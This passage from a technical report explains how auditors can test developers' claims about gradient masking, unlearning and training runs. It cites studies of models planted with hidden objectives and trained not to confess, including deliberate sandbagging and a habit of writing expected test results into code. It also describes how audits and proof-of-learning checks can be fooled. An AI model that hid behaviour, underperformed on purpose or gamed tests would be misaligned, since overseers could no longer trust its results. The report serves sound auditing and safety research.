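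| The knowledge was in the deleted module | Delete the module from the full model | Delete random regions of the same size; score general abilities too | Random deletion does as much damage, or the trimmed model still scores far above chance |
| The information is gone from the activations | Train new probes | Random labels; a model that never learned the material | The probes clearly beat both controls |
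| Further training on this subject changes only the module | Measure the gradient in each region, then train a copy and delete the module | General text | The trimmed copy has improved at the subject |
| This trait was not learned | Compare activations with the earlier checkpoint, then prompt for whatever the comparison suggests | A model fine-tuned on harmless data | The difference points to the trait, and the model shows it when prompted |
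| These parameters were frozen | Subtract the earlier weights | None | Any difference |

### "The knowledge was in the deleted module"

To test this claim, the auditor needs the full model as well as the trimmed one that users receive. The auditor scores the full model, deletes the module and scores the model again, then does the same for several random regions. Each deletion requires one round of testing and no training.

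An auditor can test what a region of the weights does by deleting it and comparing the damage with that from deleting random regions of the same size. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, about 1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it 3.6% of the time.

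Matching the number of neurons may not be enough if the test disturbs the chosen neurons more strongly than the random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter control for neurons associated with particular languages, which moves random neurons in the same layers away from their usual activations by the same number of standard deviations as the chosen ones. This control produced only about 1% of the original effect and harmed the target language no more than other languages.

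Deleting a module can produce a false pass if the module contains neurons that the whole model depends on. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that a few "keystone" neurons can have this role. In Llama 3.1 8B, random deletion had to reach nearly 10% of all neurons before it caused a comparable collapse, with scores of zero on all four benchmarks. Deleting a module that contained keystone neurons would destroy the model's biology knowledge along with everything else, and an auditor who scored only biology would think the claim was confirmed. The auditor should therefore score general abilities too, and briefly retrain the trimmed model on general text to repair incidental damage.

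Deletion can also understate what a region does. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports an experiment on neurons linked to Spanish grammatical gender. Deleting 50 of them caused errors in 1% of cases, but shifting the values of the same 50 caused errors in 49%. Likewise, deleting a module that holds some knowledge may not affect the model's performance if another part of the network has a copy.

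The value that replaces the deleted weights seems to matter less. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zero with the average weight of each matrix in a small Gemma model and found almost no difference. Row and column averages gave more variable text.

A model built in the same way but without routing is a better control than random deletion. Cloud and colleagues trained one, with the same extra neurons, for their children's stories experiment. Deleting those neurons had a negligible effect, so the damage in the routed model came from the routing. An auditor who has only the weights can't build this control, but can ask the developer for it.

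### "The information is gone from the activations"

The auditor runs labelled examples through the finished model and records the activations at several layers, then trains a new probe on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. The probe has to be new because a model can learn to defeat the one used in training, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 with an adversarial classifier. The procedure takes little compute, and good labels are usually the main expense.

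A probe can score well by memorising its training examples instead of reading something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that gives each word a fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

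Suppose one probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, while a simpler probe scores 88% and 55%. The simpler probe is better evidence that the model represents the property, because its selectivity is 33 points instead of 5. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe used. The information may still be present.

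The random-label control has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the control is a lookup table of the training words, which makes it quite unlike a real language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

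An auditor should also probe a model that never learned the material, because successful decoding doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded a lot of information even from random features. This can cause a false alarm, as with an autoencoder that Cloud and colleagues trained on only half of the digits. A new decoder reconstructed the other half with an average error of 0.08, the same as for an autoencoder trained on all ten digits. The error for the routed autoencoder was 0.32.

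The choice of labels also affects what a probe can show. A probe that separates virology texts from other texts shows only that the model recognises the topic, which a model without dangerous knowledge may also do. A more useful probe separates correct from incorrect answers to virology questions it was not trained on.

False passes happen when the auditor probes the wrong layer or when the information has a form that the probe can't read. Running the same procedure on the model from before the removal helps to detect this. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the finished model isn't evidence that the removal worked.

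### "Further training on this subject changes only the module"

A developer might make this claim about a model that will receive more training before its module is deleted. The auditor can take texts on the subject, run the forward and backward passes without updating the weights, and measure the gradient in each region relative to the size of its weights, as Shilov and colleagues did. This takes about as much compute as training on those texts once.

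The gradient shows where the next update would go, which may not be where the model stores what it has already learned. Suppose the model's answer is the sum of a kept weight r = 0.1 and a removable weight m = 0.9, and the target is 1.2. With a squared-error loss, both weights have a gradient of −0.4, although m supplies nine times as much of the answer. Dividing the gradient's magnitude by each weight's gives 4 for r and 0.44 for m, which wrongly ranks r above m. A fact that the model already predicts perfectly produces no gradient in any weight.

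Gradient sizes can also cause a false alarm. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model, Spanish text updated the kept weights about as strongly as English did, but little knowledge of Spanish leaked into them. An auditor can test for leakage directly by training a copy of the full model on new texts about the subject, deleting the module and checking whether the trimmed copy has improved. This requires a short training run, but it measures what the developer promised.

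### "This trait was not learned"

An auditor who has an earlier checkpoint can look for a trait without knowing which prompts bring it out. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples. They translated each average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

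One of the researchers' models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from data that contained only numbers. The words nearest to its activation difference included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

To check whether such a difference affects the model, an auditor can remove it and measure how the loss changes, then do the same with control directions. Minder and colleagues warn that random directions are too easy a control, because many hardly affect the model, so they used differences between pairs of real activations instead. Removing those had almost no effect in most cases.

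The method can easily give a false pass. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, an AI agent using the method could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A trait that appears only after a particular prompt may also stay hidden, since random web text is unlikely to contain that prompt.

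The difference may reflect the topic of the training data rather than what the model learned to do, which can cause a false alarm. For example, training a model to reject flattery could produce words about flattery, just as training it to flatter could. The auditor therefore has to check each lead by prompting the model.

Comparing the weights themselves is simpler but reveals less. If a developer says some layers were frozen, the weights in those layers should be identical to those in the earlier checkpoint, and any difference shows that the claim is false. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. For example, unlearning can suppress a whole subject with changes so small that rounding the weights to 4 bits removes most of them.

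### Auditors against models with hidden properties

Several research teams have planted a hidden property in a model and tested whether auditors could find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. They trained every version not to confess its behaviour. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per investigation.

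*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with human auditors. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then 80 more in which they were allowed to train them.

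The success rates below aren't comparable across studies, because each one defines success differently.

| Study | What the auditors could use | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of investigations |
| | Chat, and a helper model that writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| | Chat, and a vector that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
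| Minder and colleagues | Up to 50 prompts | Broad subject found for 39% of models |
| | Activation differences, no prompts | 82% |
| | Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Outputs and activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| | Training as well | 2 of 5 |

Access to a model's internals helped most when the auditors also had an earlier checkpoint. The agent in AuditBench didn't have one, and tools that read or changed activations raised its success rate only on the easiest group of models, from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, these tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. The three best tools worked only by giving the model different text to continue, which an auditor with the weights can always do but a customer limited to a chat window often can't.

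Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One tool showed it features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which were close to the model's hidden habit of writing expected test results into its code, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those.

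AuditBench can't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, since every model in it had a hidden behaviour. The game that included harmless models suggests that false accusations are a serious problem. In the first phase, the auditors suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying one of the two underperforming models. Probes for deception gave somewhat better evidence than reading the outputs, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The auditors didn't rely on the probes much.

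Training was the auditors' strongest tool. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored both underperforming models to full ability. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors identified the model they had wanted to deploy as underperforming and cleared one harmless model, but they also lost confidence in their one correct accusation. They ran out of time to train that model on its key test, and the rules prevented them from comparing the models with the originals.

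The models in AuditBench, the sandbagging game and Minder and colleagues' study were all fine-tuned without gradient masks or surgery. Most were trained on narrow data, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may make them easier to audit than models that acquire a bad trait more gradually. The results probably apply best to gradient surgery or preventative steering during fine-tuning on a single subject, where the data are narrow and an earlier checkpoint exists. In Minder and colleagues' study, deleting a concept from the activations during fine-tuning did little to remove the traces.

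The results are much less informative about routing during pretraining, because the data then cover many subjects and the only earlier checkpoint may be a network with random weights. But the developer names the region that is supposed to hold the knowledge, so the auditor has a specific claim to test.

### An audit from start to finish

A developer might claim to have moved a model's knowledge of hazardous biology into a removable module and then removed the module. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports enough measurements to work through an audit of such a claim. Its method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

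REX starts from a finished model and adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that biology text uses most relative to general text. In further training, biology text updates only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while both update the router. REX also switches off the new experts for general text and uses extra losses to steer biology text towards them, so it isn't a gradient-only method. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge stays outside the new experts, so after deleting those experts they apply RMU, the unlearning method that relearning attacks easily undo.

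The table gives accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions for one of their three models, Intern-S2.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| After REX training, with the new experts | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 64.3% | 82.3% |
| Random old experts deleted instead, average of five draws | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 29.6% | 81.0% |
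| The same, with the new experts put back | 61.9% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, which are then deleted | 55.0% | 82.5% |

The auditor first compares the weights of the REX-trained model with those of the original. The developer says the attention layers and word embeddings were frozen at this stage, so their weights should be identical in both models.

In the next test, deleting the new experts lowers the biology score by 15.1 points, compared with 0.5 for deleting random experts. General knowledge falls about equally in both cases. The new experts therefore hold biology knowledge. But the full model scored 54.4 points above chance. Deletion removed only about 28% of that advantage, so the claim that the knowledge has been removed is false at this stage.

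Putting the experts back gives a better idea of how much knowledge they hold than deleting them does. After RMU has damaged the rest of the network, restoring them raises the biology score by 32.3 points, more than twice the drop from deleting them before RMU. Most likely, the new experts and the rest of the network held much of the same knowledge, so deleting either one did limited damage while the other remained.

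The version meant for release scores 29.6%, close to guessing, but RMU accounts for 34.7 of the 49.8 points lost since the REX training. RMU tends to hide knowledge, so the auditor has to find out whether the knowledge behind those 34.7 points is gone.

The last row of the table suggests that much of it isn't. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. They kept the new experts attached during this training and deleted them afterwards. The biology score then rose to 55.0%, reversing almost half of the earlier reduction. The original model gained only 1.1 points from the same fine-tuning, so it is unlikely that the model learned much biology from this data.

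REX still did far better than RMU alone, whose score rose from 37.4% to 82.0% under the same fine-tuning. REX worked better on another model, Qwen3.5, where the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

An auditor should also fine-tune the public model without the new experts, as someone who downloads it would. In the developer's test, the experts were present to absorb much of what the model learned about biology. Relearning and 4-bit quantization tests would help measure the biology knowledge that remains, and probing the model both before and after RMU would show how much of that knowledge RMU only hid.

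For Intern-S2, the auditor would accept that the new experts hold a large amount of hazardous biology knowledge but reject the claim that deleting them removed it. The developer could accurately say that deletion and RMU together lower the score to near chance, and that ordinary fine-tuning reverses almost half of that drop.

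## How can an auditor examine the training run?

An auditor can rerun parts of the training to check that each update followed the declared rule. Tests on the finished weights can't show, for example, whether a developer applied a gradient mask at every step or lost it after a restart. The auditor needs the training code, the order of the data, the labels that decide which examples the mask covers, the optimiser's internal state and regular checkpoints. Developers have to save most of this during training.

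### Faults that raise no error

Suppose a developer adds a head to train a model to recognise unsafe requests, but writes `head(h.detach())` instead of `head(h)`. The program still runs, the head's loss falls, and the model's outputs at that step are the same as they would be with `head(h)`. But `detach` stops the loss's gradient from reaching the model, so the model learns nothing from it. The opposite mistake, omitting `detach` on a probe meant only for monitoring, unintentionally trains the model on the probe's loss.

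Silent faults, in which the loss keeps falling while the run trains or saves the wrong model, are common in ordinary training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses for language-model training. In two months the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 were silent. At least 16 of the 32 occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. In one run, a group of weights received eight times its proper gradient. In another, rounding cancelled the update for 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed. Some modules that developers had frozen still received updates.

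A fault can also take a long time to show up in the loss. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to change the loss by 3%.

AI companies have made comparable mistakes with rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function and affected three Claude models before anyone noticed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered a similar problem by building a system that scanned its past training runs. A company can do this only if it has kept records of those runs.

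### Comparing gradients with finite differences

A program can estimate a derivative without a backward pass by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how much the output changes. PyTorch's gradcheck tool compares this finite difference with the gradient from the backward pass. The two should agree unless the code contains a bug or someone has edited the backward pass.

An example is w × sg(w) at w = 3, where sg is the stop-gradient. The outputs at w = 3.001 and w = 2.999 differ by 0.012, so the finite difference is 0.012/0.002 = 6, but the automatic gradient is 3. If the developer has declared the stop-gradient, the auditor repeats the calculation with the second factor fixed at 3. The finite difference is then also 3, so the declared edit accounts for the whole discrepancy.

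| Code | Finite difference | Automatic gradient | Finite difference with declared edits built in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w × w | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| w × sg(w), declared | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| w × sg(w), not declared | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Hard switch with a declared straight-through rule, input 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row fails, because its last two columns disagree.

Testing every parameter separately would take two forward passes for each one, which is impractical for a large model. The auditor can instead move many parameters at once in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. A direction across the whole network could miss an error in a small region, so it's better to test each declared region separately. Rounding errors can hide small changes in the loss, so the auditor should use a small copy of the model and high-precision arithmetic.

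Finite differences don't test steps after the backward pass, such as gradient surgery or masks on parameter gradients, so the auditor has to recompute the update as well. Wen and colleagues recompute updates for ordinary optimisers from the framework's gradients in 64-bit arithmetic, and inject faults to confirm that the check can catch them. For gradient surgery, the auditor would add the projection formula to the recomputation.

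They also compare each layer group's gradients with those from an independent implementation of the model. A group fails if the relative difference exceeds four times the measured numerical noise. In a sample of these checks, the difference reached 3.44 times the noise in runs without known defects and was at least 4.35 times the noise in the defective runs that failed, so the margin is narrow. A new routing method may have no independent implementation, in which case the auditor would have to write one.

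### A parameter with no gradient can still move

A simple test of a mask is to check that the masked parameters didn't change. With Adam, this test can fail even when the mask works, because each update depends on past gradients as well as the current one. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients, called momentum, and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. The AdamW variant also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

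Suppose a weight of 1 has had a gradient of 1 for long enough that both averages are 1. At each step, the averages keep 90% and 99.9% of their old values. The learning rate is 0.01 and the weight decay is 0.1. A mask then sets the gradient to zero for one step.

| | No mask | Gradient set to zero | Parameter left out of the optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum after the step | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
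| Change from momentum | −0.0100 | −0.0090 | 0 |
| Change from weight decay | −0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0 |
| New weight | 0.9890 | 0.9900 | 1 |

The mask reduces the movement by only 9%. If the gradient stays at zero, the leftover momentum eventually moves the weight by about 0.09, as much as nine ordinary steps.

Whether this movement matters depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a layer never changed, any movement refutes it. In PyTorch, the developer can prevent this by setting the gradient to `None` instead of zero, which makes the optimiser skip the parameter. With gradient routing, a parameter may move during a masked step because the optimiser is still applying gradients from earlier examples, but the masked example doesn't contribute to the movement.

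For routing, the auditor can run the same step twice from the same saved state, changing only the masked examples. The parameters that the mask protects should end at the same values in both runs. This test also catches less obvious leaks, such as those caused by capping the total length of the gradient across the whole network, which many developers do. Suppose the cap is 5 and the protected part has a gradient of length 5. If the removable part has no gradient, the protected gradient stays at 5. If a masked example gives the removable part a gradient of length 12, the total length is 13 and the cap reduces the protected gradient to about 1.9, so the masked example has influenced parameters it was not supposed to reach. Adam's rescaling can also weaken a mask's effect, which is why GRAFT changes how that rescaling is calculated.

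### Replaying a segment

To check more than one step, the auditor restores a checkpoint, feeds in the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's state. Wen and colleagues found a run that didn't restore its optimiser's step count after a restart. This shifted the loss by as much as 3.7%, far more than the normal variation between runs without a restart, which never exceeded 0.02%. An auditor replaying from such a checkpoint could wrongly accuse an honest developer, or miss that the real run had restarted incorrectly.

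Even a correct replay rarely matches the saved checkpoint exactly on different hardware, because chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. The auditor therefore has to allow a tolerance, and should replay the segment both with and without the declared mask. The checkpoint should match only the replay with the mask. If it matches both, the segment contains too little masked data to test the claim.

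### Differentially private training as a precedent

A replay can show that a developer followed a rule, but not that the rule had the promised effect. Differentially private training is a precedent for testing both. It edits gradients to limit how much the finished model reveals about whether any particular example was in its training data, and the model's ordinary outputs don't show whether this worked.

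The standard method, DP-SGD, leaves the forward pass unchanged. It first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, so that the effect of any one example is hard to detect.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. Suppose someone tries to tell from a model whether it trained on a certain example. Their rate of correct "yes" answers, divided by their rate of false alarms, can't exceed e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance called δ. This limit is 1 at ε = 0, which is no better than guessing, and about 7.4 at ε = 2.

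Auditors can test a differential privacy claim directly by training some models with an inserted example and some without it, then trying to tell the two groups apart. If they succeed more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this test on a published method for recognising handwritten digits. The method clipped activations in the forward pass as well as gradients, so it did not act only on gradients. Its reported ε was 0.21, which limits the ratio to 1.23. The researchers trained 100,000 models on the standard images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one with a wrong label. The loss on the extra image fell below a chosen threshold in 4,922 of the models trained on it and in 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, the ratio is at least 16, so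 the true ε must be above 2.79.

The code had divided by the batch size one time too many, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The models' accuracy of 98.9% didn't reveal this. Too little noise makes a model more accurate, so the faulty version would have scored better on an accuracy test. A simple check of the gradients would also have exposed the error, because a batch's gradient was longer than the batch size times the largest contribution claimed for one example, which is impossible if the claim is true.

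Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Training that many is practical for digit recognisers but not for large language models.

### Auditing within one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an audit that avoids the repeated training. The auditor prepares many unusual examples, called canaries, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries the model saw and may skip uncertain cases. On average, half of the guesses should be right if ε is 0, and at most 88% if ε is 2, again ignoring δ. In one of the paper's examples, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 show that ε is at least 2.675.

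Such an audit can refute a claim but can't confirm one, because a better guesser might have produced a higher lower bound. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that these bounds are valid but can be well below the true value. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), audits of image models trained with ε = 1 gave lower bounds close to zero, and the results varied considerably between runs. Large errors are easier to find. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) used access to the model's internals to catch, in a single run, a batch-size mistake much like the one from 2022.

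A failed audit may not reveal the cause. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) notes that tests of inputs and outputs show that a system fails without locating the faulty component, and proposes tests that examine some of the code's internals. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of the two gradient edits, clipping and noise, by training models with neither, with clipping alone, and with both. The same design would show how much gradient surgery contributes to SafeGrad's results.

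Private training has now reached language models of moderate size. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained privately from the start with ε of at most 2. When given the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison did so at a detectable rate. But the private model scored only 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

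The guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a document could appear in the training data up to seven times. The simplest bound for seven copies of a sequence is ε = 14, which would allow a ratio of more than a million. The model can still learn a fact that appears in many different documents, so the guarantee isn't a way to remove dangerous knowledge.

### Which safety claims lack a matching test

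An auditor can check a privacy claim because it includes a number with a defined meaning for every possible example, and a test can prove that number wrong. Most claims about gradient-only interventions in AI safety don't have this form. "The model's knowledge of virology is in this module" doesn't specify which questions count, how much knowledge may remain elsewhere, or after how much retraining the claim should still hold. "The model didn't learn the trait" doesn't specify which prompts an auditor may try. Unit tests for hidden incentives give a clear pass or fail, but only in the small environments they were built for.

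The leakage figure that Shilov and colleagues measured for Spanish comes closer, because it is a number that someone else could measure again. But it describes only one subject and depends on a set of comparison models.

A developer could adapt canaries to test gradient routing. The developer would invent 1,000 people and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to include that person's birthday in the training data, labelled for removal. After the developer deletes the module, an auditor would guess which birthdays had been included. Random guessing would usually be right 47% to 53% of the time, so a much higher score would be strong evidence that parameters outside the module had learned some of the information. This could happen even with a perfect mask, because the module also runs on unlabelled text and so affects what the other parameters learn from that text. The test would not cover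 dangerous texts that the developer failed to label, which are a harder problem.

### Proving that weights came from a declared run

An auditor may not trust the training records, since the developer could falsify them. Proof-of-Learning, proposed in 2021, has the developer log checkpoints and data so that a verifier can replay parts of the run. Later researchers found ways to forge logs that pass verification, using less computation than honest training requires.

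Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make forgery harder by having the developer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints, optimiser state and batch order before anyone knows which segments the verifier will choose. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated, checking k random ones catches at least one with probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier has an 88% chance of finding one with 20 checks and a 99% chance with 44. If only 1% are false, the verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance, so a mask that failed briefly could escape notice. The method also compares gradient statistics with those of the verifier's own training run, but this comparison couldn't detect forged runs that copied genuine statistics. The tests used networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

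In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients during the replay instead of only the final weights, because clipping and scaling can hide a deviation by the time it reaches the weights. They caught every attack they tried on language, image and diffusion models, including skipped data and deliberate attempts to stay within the tolerance. But their method doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's state, which can move weights without changing the current gradient, as the momentum example shows.

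Cryptographic proofs can replace the replay and keep the data and weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four weeks to prove on one GPU. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by proving only how well the finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses.

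| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | Could it cover a gradient mask? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciCheck | Random segments, by replay | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | Yes, if declared; not tested |
| OVIG | Random intervals, by comparing gradients | 14.3% more computing | Yes, if declared; not tested |
| VeriLoRA | Every fine-tuning step, by proof | 122–249 seconds per step | Only if the proof includes the mask |
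| VeriDP | Clipping and noise, by proof | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example, up to 11.2 million parameters | Not as built, but it covers other gradient edits |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss, by proof | 41–131 seconds for the operations covered, on 512 tokens | No |

VeriDP is the closest precedent, because it proves that a developer edited each gradient as promised. A mask only multiplies some gradients by zero, so proving that it was applied should add relatively little computation to a proof of a full training step. The labels are a bigger obstacle, because a replay or proof can confirm that the mask covered every text labelled as virology, but not that the developer labelled the right texts.

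Governments could also use replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre trusted by all parties could rerun parts of a training run. This would verify practically all of the run's properties, because the operator would hand over the complete record.

### What developers disclose and what Illinois will require

Public documents on commercial models often describe training only in general terms. Anthropic, for example, says it cleaned and filtered the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 using methods including deduplication and classification, and summarises its safety tests. VaultGemma's developers published far more about their gradient edits, including the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps, because the privacy claim depends on them. The companies' own reports also revealed the accidental use of written reasoning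 in rewards.

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't mention training code. The reports developers must publish with each new model don't have to describe training methods either.

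Auditors will have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their task, so whether they see training code will probably depend on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework relies on gradient masking to remove knowledge of biological weapons, an auditor could argue that the code and the masking labels are necessary. That argument is much weaker if the developer promises only that the released model will score below some threshold on a test. A developer therefore has some control over the audit's depth, and may expose less of its training to inspection by writing a vaguer framework.

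The developer can also insist that auditors read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Reading the code may be enough to find a misplaced `detach`, but replaying a segment of the run requires computing power and permission to run the code, and the law doesn't explicitly provide for either.
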